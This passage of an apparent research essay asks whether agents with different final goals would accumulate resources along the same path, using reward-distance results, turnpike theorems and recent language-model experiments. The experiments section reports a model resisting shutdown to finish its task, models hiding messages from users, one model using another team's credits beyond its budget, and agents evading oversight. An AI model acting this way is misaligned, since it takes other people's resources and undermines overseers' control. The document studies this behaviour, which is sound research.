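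Agents that sometimes make mistakes need to have even more in common. Researchers often model such an agent as Boltzmann-rational, which means that the larger an action's advantage over the alternatives, the more often the agent chooses it. Skalse and colleagues find that two such agents behave identically only if their goals differ by nothing more than shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same, as in the copper and coal example. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 analysis of learning goals from behaviour, reaches the same result.

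Two agents with the same optimal policy can still choose differently if their choices are noisy, as the two robots at the workbench do. In the generator room, the mill is worth 9 to both robots, while the furnace is worth 0 to the paperclip robot and 8.1 to the other. With a standard noise setting (β = 1), the paperclip robot goes to the furnace by mistake about once in 8,000 visits, while the other robot does so 29% of the time.

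### Measuring the distance between goals

Exact equivalence is a strict condition, so researchers have also defined distances between goals that give an upper bound on how much one agent can lose by following the other's policy.

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC. It removes any shaping from the two reward functions and then measures the correlation ρ between them over a chosen range of possible moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for goals that differ only by scaling and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated goals and 1 for opposite ones. They prove that the first agent's loss from following the second agent's optimal policy is at most

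16K × (size of the first agent's rewards) × distance / (1 − γ).

K depends on how well the chosen range covers the moves the two agents actually make. If the coverage is good enough, the bound holds even in untested environments.

This guarantee is strong only when the goals are extremely close. Dividing the total loss by the total discounted time, 1/(1 − γ), gives the loss per step. Even if K and the size of the rewards are both 1, guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 per step requires a distance below 0.000625, or a correlation above 0.999999. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between goals guarantees a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

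*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines distances for one environment at a time, so it can prove more. Its distance is zero exactly when two goals rank all policies in the same order. If the first agent has to switch to a policy that the second agent likes at least as much as the old one, the first agent's loss, as a share of the gap between its best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. For at least one such pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

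An experiment compared many measures of the distance between goals, using 49,152 pairs of goals in small, randomly generated environments. The EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the loss from swapping optimal policies, while a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86.

Turner and colleagues use visit distributions, and those available in a given environment form a many-sided solid. Each goal corresponds to a direction, and its optimal policy corresponds to the corner furthest in that direction. The STARC distance roughly measures the angle between two goals' directions. If the angle is very small, neither agent can lose much by following the other's optimal policy. But two quite different directions may also have the same furthest corner, as they do for the two robots that go to the mill.

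A small distance doesn't guarantee near-identical paths either. Two agents with the same goal can take different routes if both routes are optimal. Each agent would do equally well on the other's route, even if the two routes share no steps after the first state.

Similar behaviour is also poor evidence of similar goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for any type of agent whose behaviour changes continuously with its goal, including Boltzmann-rational agents, some pairs of nearly opposite goals produce almost identical policies. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 values going left 0.01 more than going right, and another has the opposite preference. The first goes left 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. They behave alike because both are nearly indifferent between the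 two directions, and this kind of similarity doesn't help an aligned agent that has to keep pace with a determined rival.

Goals that conflict can't be at distance zero. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that two goals always disagree about some pair of policies unless they rank all policies alike or at least one is indifferent between all policies. An aligned and an unaligned agent must therefore disagree somewhere, but they might disagree only about how to spend resources, not how to gather them.

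We can treat the holdings each agent might have at the end of the accumulation path as the final outcomes, and compare how much each agent values them. Skalse and colleagues note the standard result that two agents agree about every possible gamble only if one agent's utility function is a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. So two agents that both prefer more resources to fewer may still disagree about some gambles.

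Two agents that always want more steel can still choose different ways of getting it. Suppose an agent can hold 1, 2 or 4 tonnes. A paperclip agent values these amounts at 1, 2 and 4, because each tonne makes the same number of paperclips. An aligned agent values them at 1, 1.6 and 2, because its principals need the first tonne more than the fourth. Each agent can take 2 tonnes for certain or a gamble with equal chances of getting 1 or 4 tonnes. The paperclip agent prefers the gamble, which is worth 2.5 to it, to the certain 2 tonnes, which are worth 2. The aligned agent prefers the certain 2 tonnes, which are worth 1.6 to it, to the gamble, which is worth 1.5.

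## Do theorems about economic growth show that different goals share a path?

The two agents disagreed about the steel gamble because it was risky. If growth is certain, and agents can convert one kind of stock into another, even agents with completely opposed goals may follow the same path for almost the whole period of accumulation. Economists have proved this in results called turnpike theorems. These theorems are the best formal support for claim (c), that an aligned and an unaligned agent would follow near-identical paths. The power-seeking theorems give it much less support, since Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources.

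### The fastest way to grow

In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann modelled an economy as a list of processes. Each process uses up certain goods at the start of a period and produces goods at the end. Doubling all of a process's inputs doubles all of its outputs. Machines, fuel and labour count as products of other processes, and no good is in fixed supply.

Let the tables A and B give the inputs and outputs of each process, and let x list how much the economy runs each one. The economy can grow by a factor α in every good at once if

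Bx ≥ αAx.

The von Neumann ray is the mix of goods that allows the largest α. For example, suppose a factory needs three tonnes of steel for every two tonnes of coal, and turns them into 20% more of both. Three tonnes of steel and two of coal become six tonnes in total, but four tonnes of steel and one of coal become only 5.5, because 2.5 tonnes of the steel have no coal to go with them and are left unused. The ray is therefore three parts steel to two parts coal, whatever anyone wants to do with either.

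Von Neumann also proved that, when the interest rate equals this growth rate, there are prices at which the processes in use break even and no other process makes a profit.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the horizon

In the problem behind the turnpike theorem, as McKenzie (1967) restates it in *Maximal Paths in the von Neumann Model*, a planner wants final stocks of goods in a prescribed proportion, and as much of them as possible, after a set number of periods. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the theorem's idea to a 1949 memorandum by Paul Samuelson, who published it with Robert Dorfman and Robert Solow in their 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow argued that the planner should spend most of a long period near the von Neumann ray, whatever the proportion. They compared the ray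 to a turnpike, or toll motorway, which a driver going a long way should join even if it is out of the way at both ends.

Their proof covered only two goods. Radner (1973) proved a much more general version in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, first published in 1961. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the ray for all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't depend on the path's length.

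Suppose an unaligned agent wants paperclips and an aligned agent wants hospitals. Each starts with the same fund, which it can put into either of two things:

- a mixed bundle of tools, power plants and computers, which grows 20% a period
- a specialised stock of the kind it finally wants, which grows 10% a period.

At the end, an agent can convert the mixed bundle into its specialised stock, but it loses something in the conversion. The table shows how much each agent ends up with per starting unit.

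| Periods | Specialise from the start | Mixed bundle, conversion keeps 90% | Mixed bundle, conversion keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.24 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 3.45 | 9.63 | 3.21 |
| 14 | 3.80 | 11.56 | 3.85 |
| 30 | 17.4 | 213.6 | 71.2 |

If conversion keeps 90%, both agents hold the mixed bundle at every horizon of two periods or more. They make the same choices until the moment of conversion, so nobody could tell them apart by watching what they accumulate. If conversion keeps only 30%, this happens only at horizons of fourteen periods or more. At shorter horizons, the two agents specialise immediately and make no choices in common.

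The same figures show how Radner's proof works. Suppose an agent spends τ of its T periods away from the mixed bundle. Even if it never pays for conversion, it ends up with at most 1.1^τ × 1.2^(T − τ). Staying with the mixed bundle and converting at the end gives 0.9 × 1.2^T. The first plan can be at least as good only if

(1.1/1.2)^τ ≥ 0.9.

The inequality no longer contains T, so it allows at most one period away from the mixed bundle, whether the horizon is ten periods or ten thousand. If conversion keeps 30%, it allows at most thirteen. In Radner's general version, the von Neumann prices measure the loss. Each period spent far from the ray loses at least a fixed fraction of the stock's value. These losses compound, whereas the agent bears the loss from its detours at the two ends only once.

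We can add the bounds for two agents. If one is away from the ray for at most one period and the other for at most thirteen, both are near it, and so near each other, for at least 86 periods out of 100 or 986 out of 1,000. This guarantee gets stronger as the path gets longer, unlike the guarantees based on majorities of goals.

In the tree and the hall of doors, each step ruled out final states that some agent wanted. The mixed bundle rules out none, because its owner can still convert it into anything. Tarsney showed that positions can't always be ranked by power, but agents that can convert their stocks late have a common measure for most of the path. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, shows that the shadow prices of goods, meaning what an extra unit is worth to the planner, also have a turnpike. Far from the end, the paperclip agent and the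 hospital agent would therefore put nearly the same relative values on steel, coal and computers.

### Early, middle and late turnpikes

*Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) brought together several kinds of turnpike theorem. According to *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012), a middle turnpike theorem shows that for any small distance ε there is a number of periods T₀ such that the best path is within ε of the turnpike from period T₀ until T₀ periods before the end. An early turnpike theorem shows that a path that starts close enough to the turnpike stays near it. A late turnpike theorem shows that endless paths eventually come together even if they start from different stocks.

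The early kind of theorem best fits the case of an aligned and an unaligned agent. Khan and Piazza report that economists have studied how the best paths from the same starting stocks to different required final stocks cluster in early periods. In the warehouse example, this gives Maya and Jonas many years of identical behaviour instead of one, without assuming that only one employer is hiring.

The shared path doesn't have to be steady either. McKenzie's 1976 model allows technology to change over time, and his proofs require good paths to approach one another but don't require a balanced path to exist. Two agents can therefore share a path that changes direction as new inventions arrive, provided both have the inventions. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) also studies how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities vary over time.

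### Different technologies and starting stocks

The theorem assumes that both agents have the same technology, and an aligned agent might not. Suppose its principals forbid the fastest process because it poisons a river, and the next best process grows the stock by 18% a period instead of 20%. The aligned agent then has a different ray. After 100 periods it holds about 19% as much as an unaligned agent that started with the same stock and used the fastest process.

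Different starting stocks matter less for the shape of the path. Doubling inputs doubles outputs, so an agent with 1% of the world's steel and coal can follow the same ray as an agent with 99%. An agent that starts with the wrong mix needs time to correct it, and the theorem limits that time. But "close to the ray" describes the proportions of goods, not their amounts. If one agent grows at 10% per period for ten periods while it corrects its mix, and the other grows at 20% throughout, the first ends up with 42% as much as the second. It never catches up, even though both hold goods in the same proportions from then on.

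Starting stocks matter more if small producers are less efficient than large ones. Growth models where returns first increase and then decrease can have a critical starting stock. The best path from above it leads to a large permanent stock, while the best path from below it runs the stock down to nothing. Two agents with the same goal would therefore move in opposite directions if one started above the critical stock and the other started below it.

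### Goals that care about the journey

Radner's planner cares only about the final state. Radner names homogeneous preferences as one of the two most restrictive conditions in his model. Roughly, this means that the planner's ranking of different mixes of goods doesn't depend on how large they are. An agent that wants a fixed amount and no more doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the hospital agent's principals need five units of hospitals per unit of starting fund, and conversion keeps 90%. The hospital agent has enough after ten periods and can stop accumulating, while the paperclip agent continues for as long as its horizon allows.

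An aligned agent probably also cares about what happens to people while it accumulates. Economists handle such concerns by giving the planner a value for every period. In the version that Kolokoltsov and Yang set out, it maximises

L(x₀, x₁) + L(x₁, x₂) + … + L(x_{T−1}, x_T) + S(x_T),

where x_t is the stock in period t, L is the value of moving from one stock to the next, and S is the value of the final stock. The turnpike is the stock x that maximises L(x, x), which is the best one to hold permanently. S doesn't affect it. Two agents with the same L and different S therefore have the same turnpike, however much they disagree about the final stock. If their L differs, their turnpikes generally differ too, and a longer horizon only gives them more time on separate roads.

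Forestry shows both cases. Suppose a hectare of trees yields 100 tonnes of timber if cut at age 20, 280 at age 40 and 360 at age 60. These yields average 5, 7 and 6 tonnes per year of growth, so a planner who wants a steady supply of timber should cut trees at 40 and keep equal areas of trees of every age up to 40. Khan and Piazza prove a middle turnpike theorem for forests with given starting and final states. Two timber planners who must eventually hand over very different forests would both keep their land close to this mix for most of a long period. But Khan and Piazza observe that a forest, unlike an ordinary stock of capital, can be desirable in itself. A planner who values old trees for their own sake has a different L and may never cut them.

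Patience has a similar effect. Suppose k tonnes of seed produce 20√k tonnes of grain, and an agent eats whatever it doesn't replant. In the long run, an agent with discount factor γ replants until one more tonne of seed yields 1/γ tonnes of grain. Its stock of seed is then 100γ² tonnes. An agent with γ = 0.99 settles at 98 tonnes and one with γ = 0.5 at 25 tonnes, although both want only to eat grain.

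### More than one fastest road

Radner's other restrictive condition is that the von Neumann ray is the only direction that maximises profit at the von Neumann prices. Without it, best paths need only stay near a larger set of equally profitable directions, known as the von Neumann facet. Tsukui proves that in one class of economies, efficient paths lie exactly on the facet for most of the planning period, but two paths can both lie on it without being close to each other. Panek proves a very strong turnpike theorem for a "multilane" turnpike. Once the best path reaches the turnpike, it stays there, except perhaps in the last period, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will be in the same lane.

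Suppose an economy based on steel and one based on silicon both grow at 20%. The paperclip agent keeps 90% of its wealth when it converts from steel and 50% when it converts from silicon, and these figures are reversed for the hospital agent. The paperclip agent then always builds steelworks and the hospital agent always builds chip factories, so they never own the same things, even though both always stay on the turnpike.

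A small difference in growth rates restores the theorem's conclusion, but perhaps only over horizons too long to matter. If silicon grows at 20% and steel at 19.9%, the paperclip agent should also choose silicon, but only if its horizon is at least 706 periods. A bound that doesn't depend on the horizon can still be very large. Its size depends on how much slower the alternatives grow, and nobody has measured this for the choices a powerful AI would face.

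### When conversion is easier for one agent

The agents may also lose different amounts at the end. Paperclips need little more than steel and wire-bending machines, while hospitals need trained staff and the trust of patients. If the paperclip agent keeps 90% and the hospital agent 30%, they accumulate different things when the horizon is two to thirteen periods and the same things when it is fourteen or more. Different deadlines also make the agents accumulate different things. A hospital agent that must deliver in five periods would specialise at once, even if the paperclip agent had centuries.

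Converting late also works only if the agent can still convert later. If an agent can train only a fixed number of doctors per period, a larger stock takes longer to convert, which lengthens the final stage, so Radner's bound no longer applies. In von Neumann's model, one agent's growth never takes anything from another, because no good is in fixed supply. Two agents that want the same land, or that expect an attack, have reasons to leave the ray, and a lone planner doesn't have those reasons.

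Some turnpike theorems apply to rivals. Kolokoltsov and Yang prove early and middle versions for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They also describe an earlier result by Zaslavski, in which such a game has two turnpikes, one for each player. In a long conflict, each side's play may therefore settle into a pattern that hardly depends on how the conflict will end, and the two patterns may be quite different.

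### Growth with risk

Investors face a version of the problem with uncertain returns. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*, compare two investors who start with equal wealth and care only about their wealth at a final date. One has a constant aversion to risk, with utility xᵖ/p for p below 1 (or log x when p = 0). The other has some utility function U that becomes similar at high wealth, in the sense that

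U′(x) / xᵖ⁻¹ → 1 as x grows.

They also assume that safe investments grow without limit. If returns are independent over time and the first investor's best strategy doesn't depend on how far away the final date is, the two portfolios become almost identical over any fixed early period as that date moves further into the future. Guasoni and colleagues extend this to some markets where returns are not independent.

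For example, suppose two investors have log utility, but the second must finish with at least 50. Each has 100 now, and safe bonds pay 3% a year. The second investor buys enough bonds to guarantee the 50 and invests the rest as the first would. With ten years to go, the bonds cost 37, so she holds 63% as much in risky assets as the first investor. With fifty years to go she holds 89% as much, and with a hundred years 97%.

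Her behaviour converges because a distant promise of 50 costs little today. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, finds that, more generally, the speed of convergence depends on how fast the price of a bond falls as its payment date moves further into the future, and on how quickly the investor's tastes approach those of the constant-aversion investor as wealth rises. The convergence is typically exponential.

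Agents whose tastes still differ at high wealth don't converge. By a standard formula, an investor with constant risk aversion puts a share of wealth into a risky asset equal to the asset's excess return divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the asset's variance. If the excess return is 4% and the volatility 20%, an investor with risk aversion 1 invests all their wealth in the asset, and one with risk aversion 4 invests a quarter. These shares don't depend on the horizon. After a century, the less risk-averse investor's median wealth is about three times the other's.

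The paperclip agent from the steel gamble is willing to take even more risk, because it values every tonne equally. This corresponds to p = 1, which both papers exclude. So the portfolio theorems don't cover the case of an aligned agent with cautious principals and an unaligned agent that doesn't mind risk, although both want as much as they can get. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) finds that the usual turnpike property can also fail if an investor values spending along the way in addition to final wealth.

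If the aligned agent serves many people, it might be less cautious about risk than most of them. Guasoni and colleagues find that a retirement fund manager who maximises the weighted welfare of the fund's members tends to act for the least risk-averse among them. This would make the aligned agent more like an unaligned one, though the more cautious people it serves might not welcome that.

### Taking resources from elsewhere

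Turnpike theorems describe how stocks grow once an agent owns them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model whether an agent would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent splits its pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Its actions may change the region's state, use up resources or add new ones to the pool. The agent's goal gives a value to each region's final state, and the agent follows a strategy that maximizes the sum of these values.

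A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need some resources at the start but never leaves the agent with fewer, and at some point yields new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least as much. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources at the start.

They prove three theorems about a region where a suitable cheap lunch is available:

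- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

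Suppose an agent can get 10 units of utility elsewhere without a region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's state can change the agent's total utility by at most 3, the agent will take the resources, because leaving them would give it at most 13. If the region's state can change the total by 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does.

These results apply to every agent that meets their conditions, so two agents that meet them for the same region will both take something from it. This is stronger than a result about most goals, but an aligned agent is unlikely to meet the conditions for the region where its principals live. An unaligned agent that doesn't care about people may well meet them there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that such an agent wouldn't leave people alone just because space holds far more energy than Earth, since Earth's resources would still be worth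 taking if they exceeded the resources used to get them.

Their example is the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits set to 0, 1 or X. In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which yields a unit of energy and turns the bit into a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it is indifferent to only one region, and there are enough 0s in the others, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it cares about a region, it leaves at most one bit there at 0.

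Now suppose there are three regions of four bits each: a garden, a foundry and a desert. Every bit starts at 0. The aligned agent cares only about the garden and the unaligned agent only about the foundry. If the aligned agent is alone in this universe, it needs four units of energy to fill the garden with 1s, and it can get them by burning any four of the eight bits in the foundry and the desert. It has 70 ways to choose those bits, all equally good. The unaligned agent, if it is alone, has 70 ways to choose four bits from the garden and the desert. Both agents might burn the desert. Or the aligned agent might burn the foundry while the unaligned agent burns the garden, in which case they have no source of energy in common. The theorem that taking resources is unavoidable doesn't apply to the desert, because neither agent needs it.

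If a fence between the garden and the foundry limits each agent to its own region and the desert, both must burn all four desert bits. But they can burn them in any of 24 orders, all equally good because only the final state has any value. A commenter on the online post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* asks how sensitive the result is to changes in the toy model. Adding this one fence changes whether the two agents take the same resources.

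Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim to predict particular plans. They compare a capable agent to a strong chess program, which we can be confident will win even though we can't foresee its next move. They also say their model covers other agents only to the extent that the agent being modeled can predict the results of its own actions in regions where others are present. If the aligned and the unaligned agent were in the fenced universe together, they would compete for the same four bits of desert, and once one of them burned a bit, the other would find an X there.

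## What have experiments that vary the agent's goal found?

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) compared agents with different goals directly, by putting a simulated human and a simulated AI in one small world and seeing which positions each valued. More recent experiments use language models and usually change the goal by changing the prompt. Most of them record whether the model takes one particular action.

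### A human and an AI on a grid

Harris and Suo's agents move around a grid of cells. To measure each agent's POWER in the presence of the other, they repeated four steps many times:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent. Each function gives a random number between 0 and 1 to every combination of the two agents' positions.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
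3. Freeze that policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Work out how much each agent then earns from every combination of positions.

An agent's POWER at a combination of positions is the average reward it collects over all the pairs of goals, with the same adjustments as in the one-agent version. Harris and Suo have the human learn first because they assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do. The AI therefore adapts fully to the human, who never adapts to it.

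They could also set the correlation β between the two agents' goals by giving both agents the same reward function with probability β and unrelated reward functions otherwise. At β = 0.2, one pair in five has identical goals and the other four have unrelated goals. No pair has partly overlapping goals, though real people and AI systems might.

On a grid of nine cells, agents with identical goals had identical POWER at all 81 combinations of positions. When the goals were unrelated, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5, so combinations that gave one more POWER tended to give the other less. The correlation rose to zero at a β of about 0.2.

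The next experiments used a maze with 31 open cells and only unrelated goals. They compared short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones, and tried a rule that the two agents in the maze could not occupy the same cell.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

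The rule made the short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lose options when they stand next to each other. It made the far-sighted agents more opposed, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI gained from being able to do this only when γ was above roughly 0.9.

The agents may still behave in the same way when the correlation is negative. In the maze, short-sighted human and AI agents both had most POWER when they stood at a junction, and far-sighted ones when they stood near the centre. Both valued the same kind of position for themselves, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Their interests conflicted because the human did worse when the AI had a good position.

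Part of this conflict comes from how Harris and Suo sampled the goals. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so the value of every cell to the human changes whenever the AI moves. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, and the correlation would be zero.

Harris and Suo describe their results as direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, at least in the settings they studied. At the end of the series, they say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. The correlations compare positions, averaged over many goals, so they don't measure how many moves two agents with particular goals would share.

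### A goal in the prompt

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues studied 23 language models in 11 simulated settings, most of them workplaces, and collected 628,653 samples. In each setting, the model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from the chief executive or marking a security alert as spam. The team independently varied twelve features of these settings. Two concerned the model's goal, namely whether the prompt gave it one and whether the model's values conflicted with those of the humans.

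Both features had some of the largest effects. When either made a clear difference to a model in a particular setting, it increased the disapproved behaviour 92% of the time. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to conflict, although individual models varied a lot.

The model behaved differently with a conflict than without one, which is a little like finding a difference between an unaligned agent and an aligned one in the same position. But the experiment only measured acts against the people the model worked for, and we would expect aligned and unaligned agents to differ there anyway. An aligned agent has no reason to hide messages from the people it works for, even if it would earn money for them in the same way an unaligned agent would earn it for itself.

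The difference may not always come from pursuing another goal, either. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification first, which the researchers counted as disapproved behaviour because time was short. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been a reasonable response to a tense situation.

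The researchers also varied whether the disapproved act would achieve its purpose. This had little effect, though it should matter a great deal to an agent that chooses acts for their consequences. They take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. They add that their hints about whether the act would work were subtler than their descriptions of the conflict, so the models may have missed the hints.

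The absolute rates in this study mean little because the first versions of the settings typically produced no disapproved behaviour, and the team then changed them until some appeared.

### Shutdown before and after the task is done

Survival is the standard example of a convergent means, and a 2025 experiment varied whether survival was still useful to a model. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a modified version of a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro works through a series of maths problems and learns partway through that asking for the next problem will shut down the machine it is running on. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted how often the model went ahead immediately.

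| Situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown prevents the model from finishing its task | 7% |
| Same, but the prompt says in advance that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, but the prompt says that shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The model complied with the shutdown in 7% of runs. Any other action counted as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the other 93% of runs did not necessarily all involve sabotage.

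The last row is the most relevant here. The model did not object to shutdown once its task was complete, so it seems to have resisted earlier in order to finish the task. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival.

A commenter under the post replied that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this. On this account, the model infers that shutdown would interfere with its goal but gives explicit instructions more weight. Another commenter distinguished a narrow form of convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would block the current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself, and thought the narrow form explained all the results.

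If he is right, two agents will both resist shutdown only when each has unfinished work that shutdown would prevent and neither has an instruction that outweighs finishing it. Designers would probably give an aligned agent such an instruction. The experiment also stops at the first response to the shutdown notice, so it doesn't show what two agents that both resisted would do with the extra time.

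### Different tasks and different models

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine is switched off. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. Some shortcuts were standard examples of convergent behaviour, such as taking resources or interfering with a shutdown. Each task had eight versions, and every model tried each version three times.

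The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Three of the tasks accounted for 73 of these cases, so the rate was about 10% for those three tasks and 1.4% for the other four.

The seven tasks differed in their tools, rules and shortcuts as well as their goals, so the differences in power-seeking between them may not have been caused by the goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues themselves write that evidence of this kind "does not by itself establish convergence across final goals".

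This study gives better evidence about whether the models took shortcuts because they were useful. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it didn't. When the official procedure couldn't succeed, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%, even though the shortcut was against the rules. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

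The models also differed on the same tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. In the budget task, the prompt gave GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 the same objective, and the official route was blocked for both. GLM-5.1 first cut costs by permitted means, then covered the remaining shortfall with another team's credits. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

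Of the shortcut cases that the researchers could confirm from the models' records, 89% began with an attempt at the official procedure. In its early steps, a model that later broke the rules therefore usually looked much like one that didn't.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) compares ordinary tasks with the explicit goal of gaining power. Seven models maintained a simulated Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks in total. A model counted as seeking power if it gathered resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. AI judges read the records, and after the researchers corrected for the judges' errors, the estimated rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. In a separate control, the researchers told models outright to seek power, and the judges detected it every time.

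So the goal made a very large difference in this setting. A model whose goal was power for its own sake behaved very differently from one whose goal was to configure a server. But the models could complete the ordinary tasks without extra power, so they had little need to accumulate it. The definition also excludes resources that a task requires, so an aligned and an unaligned agent could gather identical resources for their work and both score zero.

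### Two prompts are not two agents

When researchers give the same model two different goals, any shared behaviour may come from its training. Whether it is told to make paperclips or build hospitals, the model has the same habits of following instructions, refusing certain requests and trying familiar tools first. If it starts by checking the budget in both cases, we can't tell whether both goals favour that step or whether the model does it whatever its goal.

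*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a habit can look like a convergent step. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to move through a maze to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the route with a useless key about two-thirds of the time.

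Suppose someone gave this model two targets, neither of them behind a door, and it collected the key on both trips. The key would seem useful for reaching both targets, even though it was needed for neither. To detect this kind of habit, researchers need a version of the task in which the step has no use. How often the model still takes the step in that version estimates the habit, and only a higher rate when the step is useful counts as evidence that the model took it for its goal. By this standard, habit explains little of the shortcut-taking that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found, since the rate fell from 8% to 0.5% when the shortcut was useless.

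A prompt can also fail to give the model the intended goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses an existing test, InstrumentalEval, in which a judge model scores written answers for signs of reasoning about, for example, evading shutdown or copying oneself. According to the paper, a high score does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts. Two prompts may therefore produce different answers without giving the model different goals.

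Comparing two separate models doesn't isolate the effect of the goal either, because the models differ in training as well as in any goals they may have. In *Instrumental Choices*, the gap between the two Gemini models and the other eight was 14.8 percentage points, almost as large as the effect of blocking the official procedure. A fair comparison would test each of several models with each of several goals, to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the model.

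### Populations with different values

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following whole paths. It studies communities of agents by simulating a village of 25 residents, each controlled by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Every day, the residents choose which of three factories to work at, share its output and use up about one unit of resources each. Those who run out are removed. Residents can also give resources away, attack one another or add new residents.

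Together, the factories can produce at most 25 units a day, and in practice they always produce somewhat less, so at the start there isn't quite enough for everyone. This makes the village a hard test of how the residents treat each other.

Zhang and colleagues kept the village the same, used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time, such as benevolence, tradition or power, and tracked the size of the population. The population quickly collapsed without benevolence, and it stayed low when every resident valued power more. Removing tradition produced a short boom before the population stabilized. Changing some other values made almost no difference.

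These results count against the idea that agents in the same situation will accumulate power in nearly the same way whatever they value. But they are weak evidence about final goals such as paperclips or hospitals, because benevolence and power are partly attitudes towards the means themselves, such as whether to share resources or take them from others. Changing such a value is like changing the period-by-period value L in a growth model, and turnpike theorems already allow paths to differ when L changes.

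The population curve also doesn't show what each resident did. Two villages with the same curve could have quite different holdings, and a single early attack could make two villages' curves differ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that prompting produces only temporary tendencies and that using it to change one value may change others.

### A test that would compare whole paths

There seems to be no published study that compares how two agents with different final goals accumulate power from start to finish. Such a study is possible with current methods, at least in a simulated economy.

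The experiment would need a world with several kinds of resources, more than one way to accumulate them, and a clear point at which agents start to spend them. Researchers would train separate agents for each final goal, such as making paperclips or building hospitals, instead of giving one model two prompts. For each goal, they would train several agents from different random starting points. They would then compare the overlap between agents with different goals to the overlap between agents with the same goal.

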